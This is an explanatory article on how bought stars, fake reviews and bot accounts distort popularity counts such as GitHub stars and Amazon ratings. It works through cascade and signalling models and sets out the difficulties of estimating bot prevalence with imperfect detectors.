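# Bot-generated engagement and the decisions that rely on popularity counts

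## What is a popularity signal, and why do people rely on it?

A popularity signal is a visible count or average of other people's actions, such as stars, likes, followers, votes, plays or ratings, that someone uses to judge quality or demand. On GitHub, the main site where programmers publish and share software, any user can click a button to "star" a project, and the total appears at the top of the project's page. Suppose a developer needs a free package for reading dates out of text and finds two, one with 12,000 stars and one with 90. Reading the code of both would take an afternoon, so the developer installs the one with 12,000 stars.

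The star total is a raw count, a popularity signal in which every account's action weighs the same. A star from an account opened this morning adds one to the total, the same as a star from an engineer with twenty years' experience.

### Why people use counts

Many developers use star counts as a shortcut when choosing software. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, emailed 4,370 people who had recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most-starred projects, and 791 replied. Of the 777 who answered the question about star counts, 73% said they consider the number of stars before using a project or contributing to it, and 23% said they don't. Among those who do, about a quarter said stars had a high influence on their decision, while 29% treated them as one factor among others, such as documentation, licence and recent activity. One respondent reported noticing only orders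 of magnitude, such as hundreds versus thousands. The 73% is probably too high for developers in general, since everyone in the sample had just starred something and fewer than one in five replied.

People like counts because they are free, immediately available, and put unlike things on a single scale. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, lists cost, immediacy and simplicity among the properties people want in a metric, and warns that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important. Often, though, nobody can measure the important thing in time, so people need a stand-in, and a count is the easiest one to get. The developer would like to know whether the package will still work in two years. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives the parallel case of academic journals, whose editors would like to know whether a study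 will replicate before they accept it, but have to decide without knowing.

### Bots, fake accounts and fake engagement

People often use the word "bots" for several different problems with popularity counts. A bot is an account that software runs, partly or wholly, whether or not its owner discloses this. A fake account is one whose owner misrepresents who is behind it, and either software or a person may run it. Fake engagement means likes, stars, follows, plays, votes or reviews that someone bought, exchanged or automated and that do not reflect the interest they appear to show. Machine-generated text is text written by a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots), and either a real person or a bot may post it. In a Sybil attack, one party controls many accounts to pose as many different users.

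These categories only partly overlap, so a count can be worthless even when no bots contributed to it, and some bots may not distort any count.

| Case | Bot? | Does it corrupt a count? |
|---|---|---|
| A disclosed bot that posts weather warnings | Yes | No, so long as it does not like, vote or follow |
| A covert bot that stars projects to order | Yes | Yes |
| A person paid to click | No | Yes |
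| A real user who gives a like in return for a gift | No | Yes, where the gift and not the interest produced the like |
| A real person who posts text from a language model | No | No, if the opinion and the rating are the person's own |

People argue most about stars given in return for a gift, because the user is real and may even like the project. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) counts these stars as fake, along with stars that merchants sell and stars that users trade, on the grounds that none of them reflects genuine appreciation, use or bookmarking of the project. GitHub's rules prohibit all three kinds. Treating them all as fake seems right for interpreting star counts. If a company gives out mugs for stars, its count mostly measures the supply of mugs, even though some recipients would have starred the project anyway.

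Whether a chatbot wrote the text of a review doesn't determine whether the rating is genuine. If someone uses a blender for a month and asks a chatbot to tidy up their review, their four stars are still as good as anyone's. A seller who writes fifty reviews by hand from fifty accounts distorts the average rating without using AI.

He and colleagues also describe a GitHub project that looked like a blockchain application but contained code for stealing cryptocurrency. They suspect that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake. This was a Sybil attack if one seller controlled those accounts, but not if the seller had hired 109 separate people. Either way, visitors could learn little about the project from its star count.

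### When a count carries information

A count is informative when the people behind it acted sincerely, made their decisions mostly on their own, and gave something up to act.

Even an honest click may not mean what the reader takes it to mean. When Borges and Valente asked developers why they had starred a particular project, 52.5% said they liked it, 51.1% said they wanted to find it again later, 36.7% mentioned using it, and 4.6% were following a recommendation. An answer could fall into more than one category. A star can therefore show approval or serve as a bookmark, and a star count is not a count of users. In the same data, a project containing the original source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer gained 19,270 stars in two weeks, presumably from people who didn't intend to use the code.

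Even so, star counts do track other activity on a project to some extent. Across the 5,000 projects, Borges and Valente found a rank correlation (where 1 would be perfect agreement) of 0.56 between stars and forks, which are copies that users make to work on the code. The correlation was 0.50 for the number of contributors and 0.44 for the number of recorded changes. These figures cover only projects that were already very popular, and they compare one kind of GitHub activity with another. Reviewing other work, He and colleagues report that stars do not correlate highly with downloads and installations. Borges and Valente also caution that choosing by stars may favour well-marketed projects over well-engineered ones.

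A crowd's judgment is more accurate when its members judge independently. Suppose each person who examines a package judges it correctly only 60% of the time. If 101 people judge separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because their errors mostly cancel. But if 100 of them repeat what the first one said, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. The displayed total could be the same in both cases.

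When an action takes time or money, people have to consult what they know before doing it. Someone who spends a week moving a company's software onto a new package must think the package is worth a week, whereas someone who stars it has risked nothing and may not have opened it. Time and money also limit how often one person can act, which matters once people have a reason to cheat.

### Information cascades

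Counts can mislead even when everyone involved is honest, attentive and rational. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen through an informational cascade, which it defines as a situation where a person who has watched others choose does best to make the same choice, regardless of his or her own information.

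In a software version of their model, developers decide one after another whether to adopt a new package that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has tried it for an hour and formed a private impression, which is right 60% of the time. Each can see what the earlier developers chose, but not their impressions.

Ann goes first and follows her impression. If she adopts the package, Bob can infer that she liked it. If he liked it too, he adopts. If he didn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Bob also adopts. Carol, who is third, disliked the package, but she knows that Ann liked it and that Bob probably did. Together, those outweigh her own bad experience, so she adopts. She would also have adopted if she had liked it, so Dan, who is fourth, learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. The count of adopters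 can reach a thousand and still provide no more evidence than Ann's impression and a partial indication of Bob's.

This happens fast. With impressions that are 60% accurate, the third developer is already in a cascade 76% of the time, and after ten developers the chance that no cascade has started is below one in a thousand. Writing p for the accuracy of a single impression, the long-run probability that the crowd settles on the correct choice is

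p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

For p = 0.6 this comes to about 63%. A developer who ignored everybody else would be right 60% of the time, so the queue, however long, adds only three percentage points. Pooling 101 independent judgments would have reached 98%. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that watching other people's choices in this model always delivers less than half of the gain available from pooling what they knew. The outcome also depends heavily on the order in which developers happen to choose. If the first two like the package and the next two don't, everyone adopts it, but if the same four impressions come in reverse order, everyone rejects it.

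Cascades of this strict kind require a coarse choice. When people can respond in fine gradations, their actions continue to reveal their private views, and Bikhchandani and colleagues expect milder effects, such as slow learning and similar choices, in many settings. A star button, however, is about as coarse as a choice can be. A star count also gives less information than Carol had, because she could see who had rejected the package, while GitHub doesn't count the people who looked and left.

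There is some field evidence of this pattern. Duan, Gu and Whinston studied free software on the download site CNET and found that downloads fell steeply as a program's popularity rank got worse. They argue that cascades explain this better than several rival accounts. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the study in their 2021 survey, along with experiments in which the same songs ended up with very different rankings in separate online music markets.

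A cascade is fragile because the people in it are close to indifferent between their options. One new piece of public evidence, no better than a single person's impression, may be enough to break it. Institutions can also guard against cascades by having people make their initial judgments independently. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges voted before hearing from anyone they might defer to.

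### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe what happens to a measure once people start acting on it. Writers often treat them as one.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on measures of the money supply, and each country chose the measure that had tracked national income most reliably. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when the authorities use it for control. He recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant it as a throwaway line. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a later rewording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

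Campbell's law comes from Donald Campbell, a social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their programmes. It holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. Manheim says Campbell was looking at participants who exploit a metric, while Goodhart was looking at a statistical inference that stops working when the rules change.

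Goodhart's problem can affect popularity counts even when nobody cheats. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and the simplest requires only noise. If a project's popularity is its quality plus luck, choosing the most popular projects selects for luck as well as quality. If quality and luck vary equally and follow bell curves, a project two points above average in popularity will, on average, be only one point above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

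El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that pushing a measure ever higher can damage the goal it stands for when the gap between the two has a long tail, meaning that enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligible. In milder cases, pushing the measure further is merely useless. GitHub stars may be a long-tailed case, since the Apollo 11 code collected more stars in its best fortnight than three-quarters of GitHub's top 5,000 projects had each collected in total.

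Campbell's law involves people with something to gain, and Manheim and Garrabrant place it in their adversarial category, where someone with different aims tries to influence the measure. Campbell's example was Chicago, where people distrusted the election returns despite the many precautions around them, but trusted the census, which had few. He thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always tried to corrupt them, while politicians had only recently begun using the census to make decisions.

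A popularity count can become a target without anyone declaring it one. *Proxyeconomics* argues that any measure that decides a competition becomes a target for the competitors, and projects on GitHub compete for the same users. Even honest ways of gaining stars take effort away from the software. Borges and Valente found that promotion on social media is key to gaining stars, and they advise maintainers to set aside time for marketing as well as code, though these projects usually have only one or two people to do both.

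## How does fake engagement reduce what a count tells you?

Fake engagement makes a count less informative by letting poor projects reach totals that used to be reached mostly by good ones. A small made-up example shows that the loss can be large even when few projects cheat.

### A threshold example

Suppose a developer only tries packages with more than 1,000 stars, and that out of every 1,000 packages, 200 are good and 800 are poor. Half of the good packages pass 1,000 stars on genuine interest, and so do 5% of the poor ones, so 100 good packages and 40 poor ones qualify. Using the star count therefore raises the developer's chance of picking a good package from 20% to 100/140, or about 71%.

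Now suppose a tenth of the 760 poor packages below the line buy enough stars to pass it. That adds 76 poor packages to the group above the line, which now has 100 good packages and 116 poor ones. The probability that a package in this group is good drops to 100/216, or 46%. The good packages are as good and as popular as before, but a developer who picks from above the line will now get a poor one more often than not.

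A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. In this case, it is the chance that a good package passes the line divided by the chance that a poor one does. With genuine stars only, the ratio is 50% over 5%, or 10. Once the 76 projects have bought stars, 14.5% of poor packages pass, and the ratio falls to about 3.4. Under Bayes' rule, the developer multiplies the starting odds of good to poor, 1 to 4, by this ratio. The resulting odds are 2.5 to 1 with genuine stars only and 0.86 to 1 with the bought ones included. If the ratio were 1, passing the line would not change the odds.

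The ratio falls so fast because few poor packages passed honestly, so adding 76 more nearly triples the number that pass. The ratio doesn't depend on how common good packages are, but the probability that a package above the line is good does. On a site where half of all packages are good, that probability would be 91% if all stars were genuine and 78% with the same rate of cheating.

### A model without a threshold

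Many people look at how high a count is and not just at whether it clears some line. For them a simple model is

signal = quality + noise + manipulation,

where the signal is the count on some convenient scale, noise is luck, and manipulation is whatever the project's owner bought. Assume that the three terms are independent of one another, that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the reader knows their averages and variances. A rational reader then starts from the average quality and moves towards the signal by a fixed fraction of its distance from the average signal. That fraction is the weight:

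weight = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(noise) + var(manipulation)).

With variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for noise and 0 for manipulation, the weight is 0.67. If a project's signal is three points above average, the reader should guess that its quality is two points above average. If the variance of manipulation rises to 1.5, the weight falls to 0.33, and the reader should guess only one point above average from the same signal. The weight is also the share of the reader's uncertainty about quality (measured as variance) that the signal removes, so this share halves too. Manheim and Garrabrant described the same effect for luck, and here purchases add to the luck.

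The assumptions are not literally true. A bell curve allows for negative numbers of bought stars, which are impossible, and real counts are far more lopsided. Normality does not matter much, because the formula still gives the best straight-line estimate for other distributions as long as the terms are uncorrelated. Independence matters much more, because it requires fake stars to be equally common among good and poor projects.

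### Equal and unequal cheating

The formula for the weight doesn't include the average amount of manipulation. If every developer buys exactly 500 stars, a reader who knows this can subtract 500 from every total and lose no information. A reader who doesn't know will overestimate every project's popularity but still rank the projects correctly. The count becomes less informative when some developers buy 2,000 stars, others buy none, and the reader can't tell who bought them.

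*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and in their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can push that action higher. As the rewards for a high action grow, or as faking gets easier, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. On GitHub, the natural action would be the number of stars a project would collect if nobody judged projects by their stars. Gaming ability would include spare cash, knowledge of where to buy stars, and willingness to break the rules.

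They also find that showing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For instance, if investors start to read star counts, the counts may become less useful to developers who just want a working package, because projects have more reason to inflate them.

A companion paper adds the reader's own behaviour to the model. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider someone who sets a reward, such as a place in a search ranking, according to a number that people can inflate. One of their examples is a sales platform whose sellers can pay for fake reviews. The number each person produces is

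x = η + mβγ,

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight that the platform puts on the number, and m is how easy the number is to manipulate. The more the platform relies on the number, the more people inflate it. If everyone had the same γ, x would still reveal η perfectly, whatever the weight.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical case, η and γ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. A platform that has only seen honest data would set the weight at 1. Sellers respond by cheating, so the platform re-estimates and lowers the weight, which reduces the cheating a little. The process settles at a weight of about 0.68, where the platform is making the best use of the data it gets. Frankel and Kartik prove that the platform can do better by committing to a lower weight, here about 0.59. This makes slightly worse use of the data but discourages enough cheating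 to make the data better. Their formula gives an average squared error of 0.32 at the settling point and 0.29 at the best weight. The error is 1 for a platform that ignores the number, and also 1 for a platform that takes it at face value, even if it corrects for average inflation.

This trick works only for those whose decisions affect how much people cheat, such as a search engine or a large shop. A single developer choosing a package can't use it, because no seller of stars will notice how much weight one developer gives to stars.

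A good real-world test of the theory seems at first to contradict it. Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, studied a Brazilian exam that began as a measure of school quality and became the entrance exam for elite federal universities. The universities adopted it at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students took the same exam with different amounts at stake. When the stakes rose, the score gap between private and public school students widened by roughly 10%, which fits the idea that richer students bought more preparation. But the scores also became better predictors of whether students stayed in college and graduated, with correlations rising by roughly 10–30%.

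This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's result, which is about the natural action, because universities care about more than that. The private school students improved across a wide range of skills that universities also need, so the ability to "game" the exam was partly an ability to learn. For other counts, it matters whether the trait that lets people inflate them is worth having in itself. Cramming for an exam may leave a student knowing more, but buying 2,000 stars doesn't improve a package. The Brazilian result is therefore more relevant to a maintainer who writes better documentation to attract stars than to one who buys them.

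### When better sellers cheat more

Cheating lowers the value of the count in both of the worked models above, but it doesn't always do so. In *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, Dellarocas (2006) analysed firms that post anonymous praise of their own products. The paper showed that this manipulation makes a forum more informative to consumers if it rises steadily with a firm's true quality, and less informative if it falls with quality.

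In the continuous model, suppose developers buy fake engagement in proportion to their projects' quality, so that each project's distance above or below average doubles while the noise stays the same. Quality then accounts for 89% of the variance in the signal, up from 67%. If developers of poorer projects buy more, and their purchases halve the gap between good and bad projects, quality accounts for only 33%.

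Dellarocas's condition for better sellers to cheat more is that an extra unit of manipulation must be worth more, after costs, to a better firm. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) studied fake reviews on Amazon in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, and in a 2024 draft they restate the condition in terms of demand. Sales must rise faster as the rating goes up, so that going from 4.5 to 5 stars adds more sales than going from 3.5 to 4. They think this is plausible, given how ratings influence search results.

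Price can also determine whether good or poor products gain more from fake reviews. *Manipulation through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020) models buyers who need better reviews to justify a higher price. Good products are more likely to come close to those reviews honestly, so fake reviews win over more buyers for a good product than for a poor one when the price is high, and the reverse when it is low. If both types of firm charge the same price, the good firm manipulates more when that price is above what buyers expect the product to be worth, and the poor firm manipulates more when it is below. Free software looks like an extreme case of a low price, which would suggest the harmful result that makers of poor packages manipulate more, though adopting a package still takes users time.

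The helpful result is also harder to get at a threshold than it sounds. The table uses the 1,000-star threshold as an example and varies who buys fake stars.

| Who buys stars | Good packages above the line | Poor packages above the line | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a package above the line is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 40 | 10 | 71% |
| A tenth of the poor projects that fall short | 100 | 116 | 3.4 | 46% |
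| A tenth of all projects that fall short | 110 | 116 | 3.8 | 49% |
| Every good project that falls short, and no poor ones | 200 | 40 | 20 | 83% |

When good and poor projects are equally likely to cheat, the count still loses most of its value, because far more poor projects than good ones are below the line. (If every project bought the same number of stars, the developer could simply raise the line.) In this example, the ratio would stay at 10 only if good projects below the line were 19 times as likely to buy stars as poor ones below it. The 19 depends on the numbers chosen here, but any line that keeps out most poor projects will produce a large multiple.

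Frankel and Kartik's pessimistic result is therefore likely when people cheat for reasons unconnected with quality, such as having fewer scruples or more cash. They add that for fake reviews the link between cheating and quality may well be negative, since sellers who cheat on reviews may also cut corners on the product. Dellarocas's optimistic result holds only if higher quality leads people to cheat more. Evidence from Amazon supports the pessimistic result. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) tracked products whose sellers recruited reviewers through Facebook groups and concluded that these were mostly low-quality products.

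Taobao, the Chinese shopping site, provides a counterexample. It let sellers openly reward customers for reviews. Gandhi and colleagues cite research by Li and others which found that high-quality sellers were the ones who joined the scheme, and that the market worked better as a result. But these incentivised reviews differ in several ways from fake ones. A seller has little reason to pay real customers to describe a bad product.

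### Why a small share of fakes can matter

In the threshold example, 76 of the 1,000 projects cheat, which is under 8%, but they make up 35% of the projects above the threshold, where the developer is looking. The share of stars that are fake could be much smaller than either figure. Suppose the projects average 2,000 genuine stars each, with most of the stars going to a few famous projects, and each cheating project needed to buy 300 to reach the threshold. Then only about 1% of all stars would be fake, and someone who read that statistic might reasonably conclude that the problem was minor.

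Fake stars are concentrated among projects just below a threshold, because that is where a few more make the most difference. If the cut-off is more than 1,000 stars, a project with 900 needs only 101 more to qualify, while a project with 12,000 already qualifies without them. Anyone who announces a cut-off, or is known to use a round number, gives people whose projects fall just short of it a reason to buy stars.

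Ranking pages concentrate fakes in a similar way. If a site's users give out a million stars a week, a page listing the week's 25 fastest-gaining projects might require a gain of only 1,000 stars for a place. Ten developers who each buy 1,000 stars would then add about 1% to the week's total but take ten of the 25 places, displacing ten other projects. Visitors who use the page to find new projects would see a list in which 40% of the entries got there with bought stars.

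The incentive to fake engagement is stronger where a count feeds an automatic ranking. *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don't — Work* (Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He, 2021) notes that shopping platforms such as Amazon factor product ratings into their search rankings. A seller can therefore gain from fake reviews even if no shopper reads them, because the reviews can move the product up the search results.

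Fakes also cluster on particular projects, such as the cryptocurrency-stealing one that He and colleagues found on GitHub. Such a project hardly affects the site-wide average, so that average is no use to someone about to install the project.

### Why a thousand accounts can amount to one opinion

In a raw count, each account counts as a separate judgment. If a package's users judge it correctly 60% of the time, one favourable judgment has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. Ten independent favourable judgments have a combined ratio of about 58, which is strong evidence. If one person controls all ten accounts, the ratio is still 1.5, and a reader who treats them as ten independent judgments will be far too confident.

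*Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) compares shared and separate signals in a formal example. People in a queue face the same decision, and a signal either reveals the answer or provides no information. If everyone shares one signal, the tenth person is no better informed than the first, whereas with separate signals each new arrival gives the group another chance to learn the answer. If each signal has a 30% chance of revealing it, a group sharing one signal has a 30% chance of learning the answer however long the queue grows, while ten people with separate signals have a 97% chance that at least one of them learns it.

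Partial dependence between opinions also makes a count much less informative. If every pair of n opinions has a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand opinions are about as informative as ten independent ones.

A thousand fake accounts with one owner provide less evidence than one honest opinion. If a seller would star his own package whether it was good or bad, his star has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is no evidence of quality. Multiplying a thousand of those ratios still gives 1. In this respect a Sybil attack is worse than an honest information cascade, which at least begins with someone's real impression.

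### When a signal becomes cheap

Fake engagement also hurts people who never bought any. Economists usually analyse this using signalling theory, which began with Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Spence argued that an employer can learn from a qualification applicants choose to acquire only if more productive applicants can acquire it more easily. Otherwise, all applicants face the same choice and make the same decision, so the qualification doesn't distinguish between them.

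In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group 0.5, and for simplicity it teaches them nothing useful. The employer pays 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everybody else. If the employer sets the requirement anywhere between one and two units, the more productive workers get the education and the others don't, because meeting it costs the first group less than the extra 1 they'd earn and costs the second group more.

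Now suppose the less productive workers can also get education for 0.5 a unit. The bar would have to be above two units to keep them out and below two to be worth reaching for the more productive workers, so no bar can separate the two groups. Spence shows that when costs are equal in this way, everyone may go on paying for a qualification that conveys no information, because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest.

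Genuine stars roughly fit the cost structure that Spence required, since a good package gains stars as people use it, while the owner of a poor one has to work hard for each. Fake stars are sold to both owners at the same low price. The other costs are the risk of getting caught and the discomfort of cheating, which matters here because Spence explicitly counts psychological costs. These costs are probably higher for scrupulous people, who may also be the ones writing careful software, so faking stars can end up costing the owner of a good package more than the owner of a poor one.

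In the continuous model, suppose an honest project's quality is one point above average, with no luck either way. If no projects buy stars, its signal is also one point above average and, at a weight of 0.67, the reader guesses that the project is 0.67 points above average. Now suppose the average project buys one point's worth of stars and the weight has fallen to 0.33. The reader can't tell which projects bought stars, so they deduct one point from every project, and the honest one looks average. A project whose quality is one point below average but which bought three points' worth of stars still has one point left after the deduction. The reader guesses that it is 0.33 points above average and, despite making no mistake, prefers the worse project.

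Gandhi and colleagues surveyed Amazon shoppers, paying them for accurate answers, and found that they had reasonable beliefs about how common fake reviews were but were poor at identifying which products used them. If shoppers know only the general rate, as this suggests, they have to discount every seller's ratings, including those that are entirely genuine.

This mistrust also leads shoppers into bad purchases, but Gandhi and colleagues estimate that price competition largely offsets the harm to them, because sellers who can't stand out through their ratings have to compete on price. The 2024 draft estimated that fake reviews and mistrust together lowered the price of the median honest product by $0.06 and raised the price of the median product with purchased reviews by $0.23. Part of what shoppers save therefore comes out of honest sellers' revenue. Most packages on GitHub are free, so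 lower prices can't compensate users who stop trusting stars.

An honest seller can respond by cheating too. Dellarocas describes a "rat race" in which each firm has to spend money on manipulation or consumers will think less of it. In a broad class of cases where honest opinions are precise enough, firms of every quality would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Aköz and colleagues find a similar arms race between good and poor firms. Buyers who expect inflated reviews demand better ones before buying, so even the maker of a good product has a reason to inflate its reviews.

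## How much online engagement comes from bots?

Adjusting a popularity count for fakes requires knowing roughly how common they are. Published figures for bots range from under 5% to more than half, partly because they measure different things and partly because bot-detection software makes many mistakes.

Prevalence means the share of something that is fake or automated, whether accounts, posts, actions such as likes and votes, the content users see, or web traffic. Bots that make up 5% of a site's accounts might write almost none of its posts if they are dormant, or most of them if they post constantly.

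### What the best-known figures count

The largest figure is for web traffic, 53% of which was automated in 2025, up from 51% the year before, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026*. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, counts any software that visits a site, including search-engine crawlers and AI assistants that look something up for a user. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* uses the same research and puts the malicious share at 40%. A crawler that repeatedly loads a product page may inflate its view count, but it doesn't leave ratings or likes.

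The smallest figures come from platforms. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook, estimated that fake accounts were about 4% of Facebook's daily active users in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth. The definition of a fake account in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes accounts created to break the rules and personal profiles for businesses and pets. It may not include real people who sell likes from their own accounts, though those likes are fake engagement.

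A middle estimate is that a fifth of social media is bots. For *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million Twitter accounts that had posted about seven events or topics, including elections, the coronavirus and two superhero films. It flagged about 20% of accounts on average and 43% for the 2020 US election. Their abstract attributes 20% of the "chatter" to bots, but the figure is a share of accounts, not posts. They also count any automated account as a bot, good or bad, including one that posted public health information. They note that 20% agrees with Elon Musk's 2022 estimate for Twitter, but people who post about an election are not a cross-section of Twitter's users, so the agreement is weak evidence for either number.

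Bots' share of accounts can differ from their share of posts in the same dataset. In *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, a detector flagged 8.87% of 102,844 users as bots, and those users had written 11% of the tweets. The gap can be far wider for interactions. *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events* classified 13.4% of users as bots, but 46% of all interactions were from humans to accounts classified as bots. Either people interacted with bots unusually often, or the detector had misclassified some prominent humans whom many users mentioned.

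The share of accounts or posts that come from bots also reveals little about what people see. Moore (2023), in *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty*, describes a network of more than 350,000 Twitter bots that posted random quotations from Star Wars novels. These accounts would raise any estimate of the share of accounts that are bots, but a user who didn't follow them might never have seen one. He also cites an Islamic prayer app that accounted for about 1.9 million tweets a day, which would raise the share of posts that come from bots.

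### How bot detectors work

Outsiders can't see who or what operates an account, so they infer it from behaviour. Researchers typically train a detector on accounts that people have labelled as bots or humans. The detector learns which features go with each label and uses them to score new accounts. The researchers then choose a threshold and count the accounts that score above it.

For years the most widely used bot detector was Botometer, which Indiana University offers free to the public. *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that used 1,150 features. Some concern timing, such as the gaps between tweets. Others come from the account's network (whom it retweets and mentions), its profile (its age, or the number of digits in its name) and its text (the mix of nouns and verbs, or the mood).

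Newer detectors combine the same kinds of evidence in more elaborate ways. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts an account's history into a string of letters, with different letters for original posts, retweets and replies, and then compresses the string. A repetitive string shrinks more than a varied one, so the amount of shrinkage measures how mechanical the account's habits are. *TRACE-Bot* also uses profile data and scores from two detectors of AI-written text, and reports accuracies of 98.46% and 97.50% on two benchmark datasets of bots that use language models.

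Of the evidence used to detect bots, text is the most at risk from language models, because a bot's owner can now have every post rewritten for almost nothing. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) compared a detector that used only text with one that used only account history, such as age and follower counts. The account-history detector scored a random bot above a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the text detector and 50% for guessing. When Katyal edited the bots' tweets to have as many links and hashtags as human ones, a text detector fell from 84.2% to 78.5% on the same measure, while the account-history detector hardly changed. A bot's owner can't backdate an account but can buy an old one.

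However, bots were easier to identify in Katyal's dataset than they are in real life. A bot is much easier to tell from a celebrity than from someone with 150 followers, and about 46% of the dataset's human accounts had Twitter's verification badge, compared with 0.35% of accounts in a large sample of Twitter's public stream from 2020 to 2023.

Researchers also have no definitive list of bots to check a detector against. Varol and colleagues had people label 3,000 accounts by hand, and two people labeling the same account agreed only 75% of the time.

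### Why a good detector can give a bad estimate

Suppose 5% of a site's accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 5% of humans. Out of 10,000 accounts, 500 are bots, and the detector catches 450 of them. It also flags 475 of the 9,500 humans. That makes 925 flagged accounts, or 9.25% of the total, so a researcher who reports the flagged share as the bot share gives a figure nearly twice the true one. Fewer than half of the flagged accounts are bots.

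So many of the flagged accounts are human because humans outnumber bots 19 to 1. At that ratio, a small error rate among humans produces as many flags as a high success rate among bots. Even a better detector, one that correctly identified 98% of bots and 98% of humans, would be wrong about 28% of the accounts it flagged on this site.

Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct the estimate. Epidemiologists do this with imperfect medical tests, using the formula

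true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, this gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%, which is correct. But the result depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. With the same 9.25% flagged, the formula gives 8.2% if the researcher assumes that the detector wrongly flags 2% of humans, and 1.5% if the researcher assumes 8%. The assumed detection rate matters less. Lowering it from 90% to 60% in the original example raises the result from 5% to 7.7%.

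The formula therefore needs error rates for the population under study, and Botometer's varied widely. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, ran it on accounts of known humans. In April 2018, at the usual threshold, it flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress who were on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the figure had dropped to 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to its training data. That month it still flagged 10.5% of NASA-related accounts, 12% of Nobel laureates, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of staff at a German news agency.

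Botometer's detection rate also varied. Gallwitz and Kreil found that it missed 60.7% of the openly automated accounts in one public collection of bots. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization (2022)* cites a test in which an older version caught over 90% of the bots in most datasets but only 2.75% of a type called bursty bots. The developers later changed its training to handle unfamiliar types of bots.

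The vaccine study's flagged share, 8.87% at the same threshold, is lower than all of these false-positive rates except the second one for Congress. With the NASA rate, the formula gives a negative estimate for the share of bots. The false-positive rate may be different for people who tweet about vaccines than for NASA staff, so this doesn't prove that there were no bots among the vaccine tweeters, but the flagged share alone can't rule out that possibility.

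### The dispute over Twitter

The most cited independent estimate for Twitter is that 9–15% of active accounts were bots. Varol and colleagues based it on about 14 million English-language accounts, sampled from a tenth of all public tweets over three months from October 2015. Each account had posted at least 200 tweets in total, including at least 90 in those three months. The range reflects different versions of the bot detector and different thresholds.

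The researchers deserve credit for testing the detector outside its training data. When the results were weighted to match the full sample, the detector's first version agreed with the human labels on 86% of accounts. It disagreed on about 14%, roughly the same as the share of bots they were trying to measure. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the estimate could still be about right, but it's not precise. It describes frequent English-language tweeters in 2015, yet Wang and colleagues were still citing it in the present tense in 2026.

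Twitter's own estimate was lower than that of Varol and colleagues. Moore found that the company had estimated false or spam accounts at under 5% of active users in 2013 and then repeated this figure every year, even after purging millions of accounts. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because Twitter allowed automated accounts, such as weather bots, and didn't count them as false. In its 2013 filing, the company separately reported that 11% of active users had software that contacted its servers automatically.

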